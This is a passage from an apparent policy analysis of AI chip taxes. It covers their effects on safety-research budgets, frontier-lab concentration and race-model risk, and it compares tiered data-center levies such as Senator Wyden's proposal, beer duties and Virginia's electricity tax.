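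Even so, the study's prices show how using agents might change a safety budget. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, and Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Eight hours of a person's time cost $1,200, and testing the idea three times took about an hour and a half on an H200, which costs $6 at $4 an hour. With agents, five working for 48 hours cost $960, and 150 half-hour training runs cost $300. These sums leave out the scoring, the agents that reviewed the literature and checked the code, and the salaries of the people who set up the study.

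For roughly $1,200, a group can buy one idea from a person or about 150 tested methods from agents. If the tax raised the price of compute by 15 percent and the price of model access by 8 percent, the human idea would cost 90 cents more (under 0.1 percent) and the agents' work about $120 more (nearly 10 percent). Switching to agents would therefore expose a group more to the tax, but that alone wouldn't leave it worse off, because it would still get far more tested methods for its money than it did with people before the tax.

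The larger experiments would be harder for outsiders to afford. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on each of two bigger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, giving each agent eight H100s. The week's work on each model used about 16,000 H100-hours, which would cost $38,000 at $2.35 an hour. A 15 percent price rise would add $5,700. A research group with four H100s would need five and a half months to supply that much chip time.

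Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to take even more compute to study. Some may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and researchers would need many such runs to observe them reliably. If Chen and colleagues are right, a lack of chips could become the main constraint on groups whose main constraint is now a lack of staff.

In the last experiment, an agent worked on an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. An outside group could repeat most of the study, because the small models are public and Chen and colleagues published their code, but it could not repeat this experiment without access to that version, however much chip time it had.

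### Safety work inside the laboratories

If chip prices rise, independent researchers lose compute because their grants buy less. A laboratory's safety team competes for chips with paying customers and with colleagues who are trying to make the models more capable, so the laboratory decides which of them loses the most.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study that decision with a model of competing developers. Each developer divides its compute between performance, which helps it win the race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster:

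performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B are constants, and safety stands for the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how much extra compute helps with each goal. The exponent θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more powerful. When the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α ÷ β.

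Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer responds to a higher price by cutting both kinds of compute by 10 percent. If θ is 1.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 2.7 percent, because the less powerful system is easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 2.6 percent, because the loss of safety work outweighs that benefit. Nobody seems to have measured θ for real AI systems. The model also leaves out outside researchers, so even if θ is high and a tax makes laboratories' own systems safer, it could still reduce independent safety work.

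### More time from a slower frontier

Supporters of a chip tax could reply that safety researchers need time as well as chips. If the tax slows the training of more capable models, researchers have longer to study each generation before the next arrives. They might then learn more in total even with less compute, depending on how long the tax delays new models.

Gan's model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) can be used to estimate how long a chip tax would delay a laboratory's progress. In the model, a laboratory takes 18 months to go from automating the work of programmers to surpassing the best human experts. Its compute doubles every six months, and the speed of its capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. Gan doesn't model a tax, but one is easy to add. If a 15 percent price rise leaves the laboratory with 6.7 percent less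 compute throughout (an elasticity of 0.5), research slows by 3.4 percent and the laboratory finishes about 12 days later. With an elasticity of 1, the delay is about 24 days. The real delay would be shorter because chips the laboratory already owns would be untaxed.

A 12-day delay adds 2.2 percent to the 18 months. A group with a fixed grant for compute has 13 percent less of it per month, so it still has 11 percent less over the whole period. It gets more research done only if its work doesn't depend much on compute. It breaks even if each 1 percent cut in compute reduces its output by about 0.15 percent, or about 0.3 percent if the delay is 24 days. A group that tests closed models and is short of staff might well lose less than that, but one that trains its own models almost certainly wouldn't. The extra days also help only if someone pays the researchers for that time.

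More safety knowledge wouldn't be enough to make slower AI development a net gain, because delay can add to the danger. Gan distinguishes the risk of using a model of a given capability, which accumulates each month, from the risk of each step to a more capable model. Slower development leaves the risk of each step unchanged but prolongs the monthly risk. For a net gain, what researchers learn in the extra time has to reduce total risk by more than the longer exposure adds, and laboratories have to act on what outsiders find.

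The tax would also have to slow every leading laboratory. If it applied only in the United States, a competitor abroad could continue at full speed, and researchers would gain time to study only the American models. Gan's model accounts for a rival by capping any delay at 12 months, and a delay of 12 or 24 days would be far below that cap.

The slowdown would gain researchers so little time that the tax revenue may matter more to them. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that a tax on AI chips could fund safety research (Stanford GSB, 2026). The $7,500 tax on one $30,000 chip would cover nearly all of the extra $7,850 the two researchers in the table need to run their experiments as planned.

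## Whether greater concentration would be a harm

The objection to a flat chip tax depends on greater concentration being harmful. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe would call concentration a benefit, since a government can watch five developers more easily than fifty. People disagree partly because "concentration" can mean either that a tax leaves fewer frontier laboratories or that it leaves the same laboratories with fewer outside researchers to check their work. Good reasons for wanting the first outcome may not support the second.

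### Why fewer developers might be safer

A few companies can reach an agreement more easily than many can. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed him. Later that month six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

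Concentration also makes inspection easier. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can use chips to track AI development, because large clusters are easy to detect and measure. As long as more compute produces better models, the most capable models will probably come from a few developers that a government can regulate by tracking their chips.

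A larger group of developers is also more likely to include a reckless one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programs working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each program independently had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5 percent with five programs and about 52 percent with 72.

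Competition can make even careful developers take risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company may lose customers to a less cautious rival if it delays a release for more testing. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2020) recommends taxing AI partly because a tax would raise the amount of research a team needs to compete, which would presumably keep weaker teams out.

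### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument about competition mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

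A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams' choices depend on what they know. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when each team chooses

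s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. A team with many rivals takes more risks because it probably wouldn't have won by being careful.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the risk depends only on the top two teams. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by giving up more safety than the gap in capability between them, Δ. The leader lowers its safety just far enough that overtaking isn't worth the risk to the runner-up, which happens at s = Δ ÷ e. Adding teams increases the risk because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability.

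The table applies the paper's formulas with the illustrative values e = 1 and μ = 2. With these values, the largest possible difference in capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
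| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Having fewer teams can make the race more dangerous rather than safer if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. The risk is lower with five because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

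Enmity can matter more than the number of teams. In the last column of the table, halving enmity (e) with five teams reduces the risk from 67 to 45 percent, more than going from five teams to three does.

A chip tax that moves compute shares by about a percentage point without driving any team out could still change the gap between the top two. In the earlier example where Google pays less tax because of its in-house chips, concentration among the five frontier developers rises slightly, while Google DeepMind closes about half of OpenAI's lead in compute. If compute were a proxy for capability and every team knew the others' capabilities, the leader would respond by cutting its safety by about half, so risk would rise along with concentration.

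### How far to trust the model

The race model describes small buyers poorly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that, averaged over capabilities, every firm in the model has an equal chance of winning, which is plainly untrue of a university department with eight chips. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how safe their own systems are. It includes no regulator or outside tester, so it can't show what either contributes.

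Other research gives a less favorable picture of a race with a clear leader. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers in a two-player race game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If a lagging team can cause one too, a wide gap is less reassuring. However, a game played by volunteers is weak evidence about companies.

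Jensen and colleagues let developers in their race model pay different prices for compute. If one developer gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals can't compete, and it can make its system very safe. A smaller discount can make a disaster more likely, because it intensifies the race without ending it. A flat tax could create only modest differences in price, so it is much more like the smaller discount. But developers can't leave the race in their model, so it can't show what would happen if the tax put one out of business.

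Competition can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another company's AI. Competing on safety leads them to invest more in it, but competition also lowers the profits that pay for the investment. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so the evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger.

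Gan's model supports the view that laboratories race harder when there are more of them. Each laboratory considers only part of the danger its speed adds, and that part shrinks as the number of laboratories grows. His main example has three laboratories racing and assumes, based on another group's scenario, that the transition to superhuman AI takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would lengthen the transition to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1 percent. These results are illustrative because they depend on the borrowed assumptions.

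But the limit in that example works without removing any laboratory. Gan also finds that the three would slow to the same pace if each published its capability research immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish more slowly and less completely, and publication also helps foreign rivals. Still, the result counts against the view that safety requires a smaller, more closed industry.

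### Why concentration might be dangerous

Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Computational Power and AI*, argue that concentrated compute gives the companies that control it more economic and political power. They also reverse the argument about racing, claiming that concentration itself encourages cloud companies to protect their dominant positions by releasing products too early. The two views are compatible if a few large companies can race as hard as many companies. In the table above, the chance of disaster is still 42 percent with two teams that know each other's capabilities.

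Much of this power comes from contracts. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies, reports that as of spring 2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue and also sold it more than $1 billion of services a year. The institute argues that cloud companies benefit whether compute is scarce or plentiful, because they control the supply when it is scarce and their own costs fall when AI becomes more efficient.

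Sastry and colleagues worry more about governments. They write that companies that supply compute don't seem to have used their position for political ends so far, though they might later. Central control over compute could let officials suppress dissent, or let companies that influence those officials use the state's power for themselves. A flat tax carries less of this risk than a licensing system, because officials don't decide who gets the chips.

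Companies can also use their size to influence the rules that apply to them. A participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, said the AI race leads to more lobbying for deregulation by very large AI providers. A chip tax would give these companies something new to lobby against, but it would hardly change their influence. Hyperscalers with 73 percent of the world's chips would have about as much influence in Washington as they would with 71 percent.

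The effect on independent testing is a more serious concern. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that frontier companies have an incentive to test too little and to underreport the risks they find, so that they can release models sooner. Even if a company's safety team is excellent, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has published everything it found.

A small loss of outside research would weaken this check only slightly. Suppose 100 independent projects each have a 1 percent chance of finding a dangerous flaw that a company missed or kept quiet about. The chance that at least one finds it is 63 percent. If a tax raised the cost of each project by 3 percent and funders could pay for only 97, the chance would fall to 62 percent. If compute were the projects' only cost and became 15 percent more expensive, funders could pay for 87 and the chance would be 58 percent. Most of the lost research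 would be on open-weight models, and some of that research develops the methods that testers use.

Dependence on a few suppliers could grow by more than compute shares suggest. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes startups that give larger companies access to their innovations in exchange for computing power. If a tax closed some specialist clouds, more startups might have to accept such deals. Specialist clouds can also depend on large companies. According to the AI Now Institute, CoreWeave's financial documents showed when it went public in 2025 that almost all of its business came from Microsoft and other large technology companies.

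Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but objects to letting a few private companies decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a shared research commons with enough resources to compete. A chip tax would make such a commons more expensive to equip, but the commons would need far more money than the tax would take from today's outside researchers.

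### Fewer laboratories or fewer outsiders

A flat tax is more likely to reduce research outside the frontier laboratories than to reduce the number of those laboratories. Anthropic could easily cover a 10 percent rise in its compute costs from its cash reserves, while a research group with a fixed grant would have to buy less compute.

The arguments for having fewer developers give little reason to welcome concentration that comes from researchers losing compute. Universities don't pressure OpenAI to shorten its safety tests, because it doesn't fear that one will release a better model first. Regulators would still have as many laboratories to inspect, because they wouldn't have inspected the researchers who lost compute. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale compute from controls on computing power.

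Small groups could still be dangerous, since some specialized models need much less compute than frontier systems. But a 10 percent price rise would do little to stop them, because it would add only $100 to a $1,000 project. It would also affect safety researchers as much as anyone planning to cause harm.

Treating small groups as full competitors in the race model makes little difference. Suppose the values in the table stayed the same and all 72 programs in the 2020 survey were equal teams that knew one another's capabilities. If the tax closed ten of them, the chance of disaster would fall from 97.3 to 96.8 percent.

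The race model suggests one argument against outside researchers, which is that they might reveal how capable each laboratory is, and more knowledge makes the race riskier. But other models suggest the opposite. Gan cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace. An outsider who finds a safety flaw also helps rivals much less than one who measures which laboratory is ahead.

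In a severe downturn, a tax might push a struggling frontier laboratory out of the race, probably the weakest one. If the teams know one another's capabilities, losing the fifth-ranked team doesn't change the risk, because the gap between the top two stays the same. The fall from 67 to 61 percent in the table is an average that includes cases in which the missing team would have been one of the leaders.

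The argument for fewer developers is more relevant to a startup that might become the sixth frontier laboratory. With the values in the table, a sixth team of unknown capability would raise the risk from 67 to 72 percent, so keeping it out would count as a benefit of the tax. But a startup that can raise hundreds of millions of dollars to train its first model would seldom give up because compute cost 10 percent more.

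## Rates that rise with the size of the buyer

A legislator who wants to tax chips without reducing the compute available to universities and startups could charge those buyers a lower rate. A tiered levy does this by raising the rate with the size of the buyer or the number of chips it buys. None of the main federal proposals of 2026 is a tiered levy on chips. But several plans to tax data centers treat large and small operators differently, and their drafters have run into most of the problems a tiered chip levy would face.

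### An allowance or a jump

The simplest tiered tax gives every buyer a tax-free allowance each year and applies the full rate only to purchases above it, much as income tax brackets do. Alternatively, a buyer who exceeds a threshold could owe tax on every chip, including the first. The table compares the two designs for a $30,000 chip, a 25 percent rate and a cutoff of 1,000 chips a year.

| Chips bought in a year | Tax if the rate applies only above 1,000 | Tax if crossing 1,000 triggers the rate on every chip |
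|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 1,001 | $7,500 | $7,507,500 |
| 1,200 | $1.5 million | $9 million |
| 2,000 | $7.5 million | $15 million |
| 100,000 | $742.5 million | $750 million |

With the jump, one extra chip costs a company more than $7.5 million. Economists call a jump in the total bill a "notch", and they call a cluster of taxpayers just below it "bunching".

Suppose a company would buy 1,400 chips at $30,000 each and 1,200 at $37,500, and the value of each additional chip falls in a straight line. The thousandth chip is then worth $45,000 to it. The next 200 are worth $41,250 each on average, $11,250 more than Nvidia charges, for a total gain of $2.25 million before tax. With an allowance, the company owes $1.5 million in tax on those 200 chips, so it still benefits from buying them. With the jump, it owes $9 million on all 1,200, so it stops at 1,000.

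If larger companies respond to price in the same proportion, any company that would have bought between 1,000 and about 2,060 chips without the tax does best to buy exactly 1,000. With an allowance, only companies that would have bought up to about 1,170 stop at 1,000, because the next chip isn't worth the taxed price of $37,500 to them. The jump does the most damage to growing startups and specialist clouds, which are also the companies most likely to challenge the largest buyers. The choice of schedule would make little difference to a hyperscaler that buys 100,000 chips.

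Every buyer, including hyperscalers, gets the allowance, but it takes only 1 percent off the bill for 100,000 chips. It also doesn't weaken the tax's effect on a hyperscaler's decisions, because each additional chip still costs $37,500.

### What beer duties do

Governments have long taxed small brewers at lower rates. Section 5051 of the US Internal Revenue Code sets the beer tax at $16 a barrel on a brewer's first 6 million barrels a year and $18 on the rest. A domestic brewer that makes no more than 2 million barrels a year pays only $3.50 a barrel on its first 60,000. These rates work like income tax brackets, except that a brewer that passes 2 million barrels loses the $3.50 rate and owes another $750,000. That adds only 2.4 percent to the about $31 million it already owes.

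Until 2023 the United Kingdom halved the duty for brewers that made up to 5,000 hectoliters a year. A brewer that grew larger kept the same saving in pounds up to 30,000 hectoliters. Beyond that the saving shrank, reaching zero at 60,000. The total bill never jumped, but the duty on each additional hectoliter doubled at 5,000. Some brewers called this a cliff edge that discouraged them from growing. In August 2023 the government introduced a new relief based on the amount of pure alcohol produced instead of the amount of beer.

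The complaints don't prove that brewers limited production to stay under the 5,000-hectoliter threshold, since a brewer above it also had a commercial reason to want the rules changed. Most breweries are small regardless of the tax, so a large number below the threshold would prove little. Bunching would show up as an unusual cluster of breweries just below the threshold and a gap just above it.

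Beer duties are a good precedent for the rate schedule but a poor one for collecting the tax. The duty rate depends on the brewer's own output, which the brewer knows and the tax authority can check by inspecting the brewery. A tiered chip levy would depend on the size of the customer, as if a brewer had to charge more duty on a keg for a large pub chain than on the same keg for a village inn.

### The illustrative market again

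In the invented market where large buyers start with 90 percent of compute, their elasticity is 0.5 and small buyers' elasticity is 1. This time the government charges the 25 percent tax only to large buyers.

If chip makers can expand or cut output at a constant price, large buyers pay 25 percent more and small buyers pay the same as before. Large buyers' use falls from 90 units to 90 ÷ 1.25^0.5, or 80.5. Small buyers still use 10, so the large buyers' share is 80.5 ÷ 90.5, or 89.0 percent.

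If chip makers can't change their output, the price has to adjust until buyers want exactly 100 units again. Let p be the seller's new price as a fraction of the old one. Small buyers pay p and large buyers pay 1.25p, so

90 ÷ (1.25p)^0.5 + 10 ÷ p = 100

The solution is p = 0.836. The seller's price falls by about 16 percent, and large buyers pay 1.25 × 0.836 = 1.045, which is 4.5 percent more than before the tax. Their use falls to 88.0 units. Small buyers' use rises by about 20 percent, to 10 ÷ 0.836, or 12.0 units.

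| Illustrative case | Large buyers pay | Small buyers pay | Large buyers' use | Small buyers' use | Large buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $30,000 | $30,000 | 90 | 10 | 90.0% |
| Flat tax, constant seller's price | $37,500 | $37,500 | 80.5 | 8 | 91.0% |
| Tax on large buyers only, constant seller's price | $37,500 | $30,000 | 80.5 | 10 | 89.0% |
| Tax on large buyers only, fixed output | $31,350 | $25,080 | 88.0 | 12.0 | 88.0% |

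If the seller's price stays constant, exempting small buyers gives them 25 percent more compute than they would have under the flat tax, lowers the large buyers' share by two percentage points, and reduces government revenue by 9 percent. If the price rises by 10 percent, which is more realistic, the large buyers' share would fall to 89.6 percent.

The 20 percent gain under fixed output depends on Nvidia cutting its price to everyone. If Nvidia kept its price at $30,000 and divided its chips in proportion to orders, large buyers' orders would fall by 10.6 percent and small buyers would get about 11 of every 100 chips instead of 10. Small buyers' gain would be about half as large, and all of it would come from fewer orders competing for the same supply.

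### Who counts as the buyer

A flat tax is easy for a manufacturer to collect, because it adds the same percentage to every invoice. With a tiered tax, Nvidia would have to know how many chips each customer had bought that year, including those from AMD. Many chips go to server makers first, and Nvidia may not know who ends up with them. The government could instead require large buyers to file an annual return, but it would have to identify those buyers.

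A harder problem is that small buyers often rent their compute from large ones. When Amazon buys a chip and rents it to a startup, Amazon pays the full 25 percent under a levy based on the buyer's size. Suppose small buyers own half of their 10 units and rent the other half from hyperscalers that pass on the whole tax. If the seller's price stays constant, small buyers keep the 5 units they own and cut the rented 5 to 4. Large buyers again use 80.5 units, so their share is 89.9 percent, almost exactly what it was before the tax. If small buyers rented everything from hyperscalers, large buyers' share would be 91.0 percent, the same as under a flat tax.

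The levy would therefore protect customers of small specialist clouds and university groups with their own servers, but not a startup that rents computing power from Amazon. A shortage would reduce the effect on the startup, because Amazon could then pass on less of the tax.

Congress could base the rate on the final user instead. A cloud company knows how many hours it bills to each customer, so it could pay the lower rate on the share of hours that small customers use. But the tax is due when the company buys the chip, and a student may use that chip in its first year and a frontier laboratory in its second, so the company would have to estimate the split and correct it later. Faivre and Cen list AI developers, companies that deploy AI, and data-center owners as possible payers of an AI tax. They warn that careless design can put the burden on the wrong companies or encourage companies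 to game the rules.

### How to measure size

The simplest measure of a buyer's size is the number of chips it buys each year, but this can make a new company look like a large one. A startup that buys 5,000 chips in its first year and none for the next four would look bigger in that first year than a company that already owns 10,000 and buys 2,000 every year. If the tax authority averaged purchases over five years, the startup would count as buying 1,000 a year and the established company 2,000. A simple count also gives an old chip the same weight as a new one that is several times as fast.

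The amount of compute a company holds is closer to what critics of concentration worry about. To base rates on it, the government would need a register of chips and an official way to convert one kind into another. It would also have to decide whether rented chips count, because if they don't, a frontier laboratory that rents all its compute would be treated as holding none.

In current bills, size is usually measured by power capacity, perhaps because utilities already meter it. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) covers data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more. A House bill by Representative Kristen McDonald Rivet would deny bonus depreciation to data centers above 50 megawatts, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, suggests a threshold of 20 megawatts.

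These thresholds are high for anyone but a cloud company. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 20-megawatt data center costs about $760 million to build and a 50-megawatt one $1.9 billion. Either threshold would spare nearly every university and most startups that own their machines. But power capacity is measured per building, and a company can own many buildings. A power threshold also becomes looser as chips improve. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, a 20-megawatt site can hold twice the compute and still count as small.

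Size thresholds can also favor large buyers. Bloomberg Government's *California Data Center Bill Shows Skepticism of Development Costs* reports that Florida ended its sales-tax exemptions in 2025 for data centers with less than 100 megawatts of capacity. As in Texas, the largest data centers there are exempt from a tax that smaller ones pay.

Tests of a buyer's size based on asset value and annual spending apply to different companies. Hyperscalers own a lot of equipment, so they are easy to identify with an asset test. OpenAI and Anthropic own much less because they rent most of their compute, but their spending on it is easy to see. A spending test can also cover a company soon after its spending surges, as Anthropic's has since 2023. But any threshold in dollars needs regular updating, because a company's spending can rise when rents do, even if it uses no more compute.

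### Splitting and resale

An allowance gives a large buyer a reason to split its purchases among subsidiaries. A company that buys 100,000 chips could set up 100 subsidiaries to buy 1,000 each and save $742.5 million a year. If each subsidiary cost $100,000 a year to run, all 100 would cost only $10 million a year.

The standard remedy is a related-party rule, which adds together the purchases of companies under common control. The US beer tax treats breweries as one brewer if the same owners hold more than 50 percent of each. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill on the cost of expanding the electricity grid, has a similar rule for data centers. Its 20-megawatt threshold covers demand at one site or across several sites under common ownership or control, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). A project built in phases counts from the start if its owner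 can reasonably expect it to reach 20 megawatts. The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*, and it then went to the House.

Wyoming legislators argued over the same problem on November 30, 2026. A committee voted 13 to 1 for a bill to tax data centers like factories if they occupy at least an acre. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Legislators Advance Bill To Tax Big Data Centers Like Factories* (2026) reports that Representative J.R. Riggins asked whether the acre meant the building or the whole site, since a company could put several smaller buildings on five acres. Senator Cale Case, who had proposed the threshold, thought companies with multimillion-dollar projects wouldn't bother splitting them up to avoid the tax.

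Case may be right about Wyoming, where the bill would raise the taxable share of a property's value by only two percentage points. If the local tax rate were 7 percent of taxable value, the owner of a $100 million data center would pay another $140,000 a year. A 25 percent tax on $100 million of chips would be $25 million, which a company might go to a lot of trouble to avoid even if it would ignore an extra $140,000.

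Rules based on ownership can also miss control by contract. The company that borrowed $35 billion to buy chips for Anthropic's use could exist only to serve Anthropic even if the two had no owners in common. A chip levy based only on ownership would then treat the company as a separate buyer.

Resale is a simpler way around the tax. If large buyers pay $37,500 for a chip that costs a small buyer $30,000, a university could buy 1,000 chips tax-free and sell them to a hyperscaler for $36,000 each. The university would make $6 million and the hyperscaler would save $1.5 million. The government could collect the unpaid tax whenever an untaxed chip changes owners within, say, five years of purchase. It would also need to apply this rule to rentals, because the university could keep the chips and rent them to a frontier laboratory.

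Under strict rules on resale and rental, a research group whose project ends early would have to leave its chips idle or pay the tax to pass them on. A sensible rule would let the group sell or rent them tax-free to another small buyer, but someone would then have to check that buyer's size too.

### Senator Wyden's plan

The most detailed federal attempt to tax large operators more heavily is Senator Ron Wyden's data-center tax. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, an August 2026 white paper by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff, would tax operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate." The tax would exclude small local operators that don't sell data-center services to a hyperscaler. It would also exclude a company's own IT department if the department is small, directly owned by the company and used to serve its workforce, as long as the company doesn't sell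 AI, cloud computing or similar services.

These exclusions fit some small users of compute better than others. A university server room that only staff use may well count as an IT department, though the white paper doesn't mention universities. A startup that sells an AI product from its own servers wouldn't, so it would have to qualify as a small local operator. A small specialist cloud provider could lose its exclusion by renting to Microsoft, which gives it a reason to prefer startups and researchers as customers. But it may also need a large customer's contract to borrow money for its chips.

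The white paper suggests two further thresholds. A massive operator could be any business with more than $25 billion in data-center assets, measured at original cost before depreciation. A major payor could be any taxpayer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data-center services. By Epoch AI's estimate, $25 billion would build about two-thirds of a gigawatt of data-center capacity, so a hyperscaler would easily exceed the asset threshold. A frontier laboratory that rents its computing power would more likely meet the spending threshold.

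The two thresholds determine which data centers have to use a minimum figure for their receipts, and neither triggers a higher rate. This figure exists because a company that runs its own AI on its own chips doesn't bill itself for using them. The minimum is the sum of part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator pays tax on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever is greater.

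Suppose Google uses a one-gigawatt data center entirely for its own models and charges itself nothing. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of such a data center at $8.5 billion. Adding an assumed profit margin of 10 percent gives deemed receipts of $9.35 billion, and a 3 percent tax on them comes to about $280 million. If Google instead rented out the whole data center for $12 billion, it would pay $360 million.

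A chip levy could use the same method to price in-house chips such as Google's TPUs. It would add an assumed profit to what Google spends on designing and making them, so Google could not choose a price that suited it. The taxable price would depend heavily on the size of that profit. Adding 10 percent to a chip that cost $13,000 gives a price of $14,300, far below the $30,000 that other buyers pay Nvidia for an equally capable chip.

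The minimum applies to every data center that a massive operator owns, leases or operates, and to any data center where a major payor uses more than half of the services. A company could avoid the second rule by spreading its use across more data centers. A frontier laboratory that needs 400 megawatts, for example, could take 45 percent of each of nine 100-megawatt data centers instead of renting four outright. The operators could then report their actual receipts, even if they had agreed to a low price in return for something else. The white paper would also apply the rules when the largest companies use loans, guarantees or other financing to control a data center without owning it, a provision aimed at deals like the one that supplies Anthropic.

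The white paper also exempts the share of a data center's assets that dates from before 2024, except for the largest companies. In its example, a data center with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 pays 20 percent less tax. This rule would deny hyperscalers the windfall they would get from a chip tax that spared all existing chips. A startup founded in 2025, like Google, would get no benefit from the exemption.

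Public Citizen supports excluding small operators but worries that hyperscalers will use the exclusion themselves. It asks the committee to define "small" and suggests that these operators register with the Internal Revenue Service. Registration would make it easier to detect companies that split themselves up to qualify, but it would also bring back some of the paperwork that a flat tax avoids.

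Wyden published draft legislation on October 23, 2026. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes an excise tax on data-center operators and the loss of several tax breaks. The tax rate would be higher for data centers that hyperscalers use, but it is still "to be determined," according to Mayer Brown, so nobody can yet calculate how much more a hyperscaler would pay than anyone else.

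The draft does set a numerical threshold for real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and can deduct the dividends they pay to investors. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* says the draft would stop a trust from counting rent from a newly acquired data center toward the income it needs to keep its status as a trust. The rule applies if the data center has a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts and the trust has less than 80 percent of its stock trading on a public exchange. Cato objects that two similar buildings would be taxed differently because of who owns them. The Tax Foundation, another critic of higher business taxes, complains more generally that the Warner and Wyden plans draw arbitrary lines between companies and investments.

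Every size threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since nothing important changes between 24.9 and 25 megawatts. But this is a bigger problem for a rule that removes a whole tax benefit at 25 megawatts than for an allowance, where a buyer who goes slightly over pays only slightly more tax.

Wyden is due to chair the Finance Committee in 2027, which improves his plan's chances. The law firm Akin thinks Congress may remove tax breaks for data centers, a step with support in both parties, before it takes on a broad excise tax.

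### Electricity taxes

Senator Elizabeth Warren would measure size by electricity use. Particle News' *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections* describes a "reasonable" excise on the energy data centers use, scaled so that the largest operators pay the most. That could mean a rate that rises with use, which would charge large operators more for each unit of compute, or a flat rate, under which they would pay more only because they use more electricity. At a flat 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, for example, an operator that uses a thousand times as much electricity pays a thousand times as much tax.

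Virginia considered a tiered charge and then enacted a flat one. In June 2026 the state Senate's finance committee proposed a fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on data centers' diesel generators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). The rate depended largely on how much a generator pollutes, so a small operator with old generators would have paid more per kilowatt than Amazon with new ones. The Fredericksburg Free Press lists $45 per kilowatt for the dirtiest models and $37 for some of the same models with cleaner equipment added.

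The final deal dropped the generator fee. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges every operator $0.011 per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028. A one-gigawatt data center running at full power all year would owe about $96 million, or 1.1 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the center's yearly cost. A 25 percent chip tax would add several times as much if sellers passed all of it on to buyers.

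The state can keep at most $600 million of the revenue a year, which the tax raises when total use is about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. It refunds the rest, minus administrative costs, to operators in proportion to the tax they paid. If total use reached 80 billion kilowatt-hours, the effective rate would fall to about 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour for everyone, so the cap doesn't favor large or small operators.

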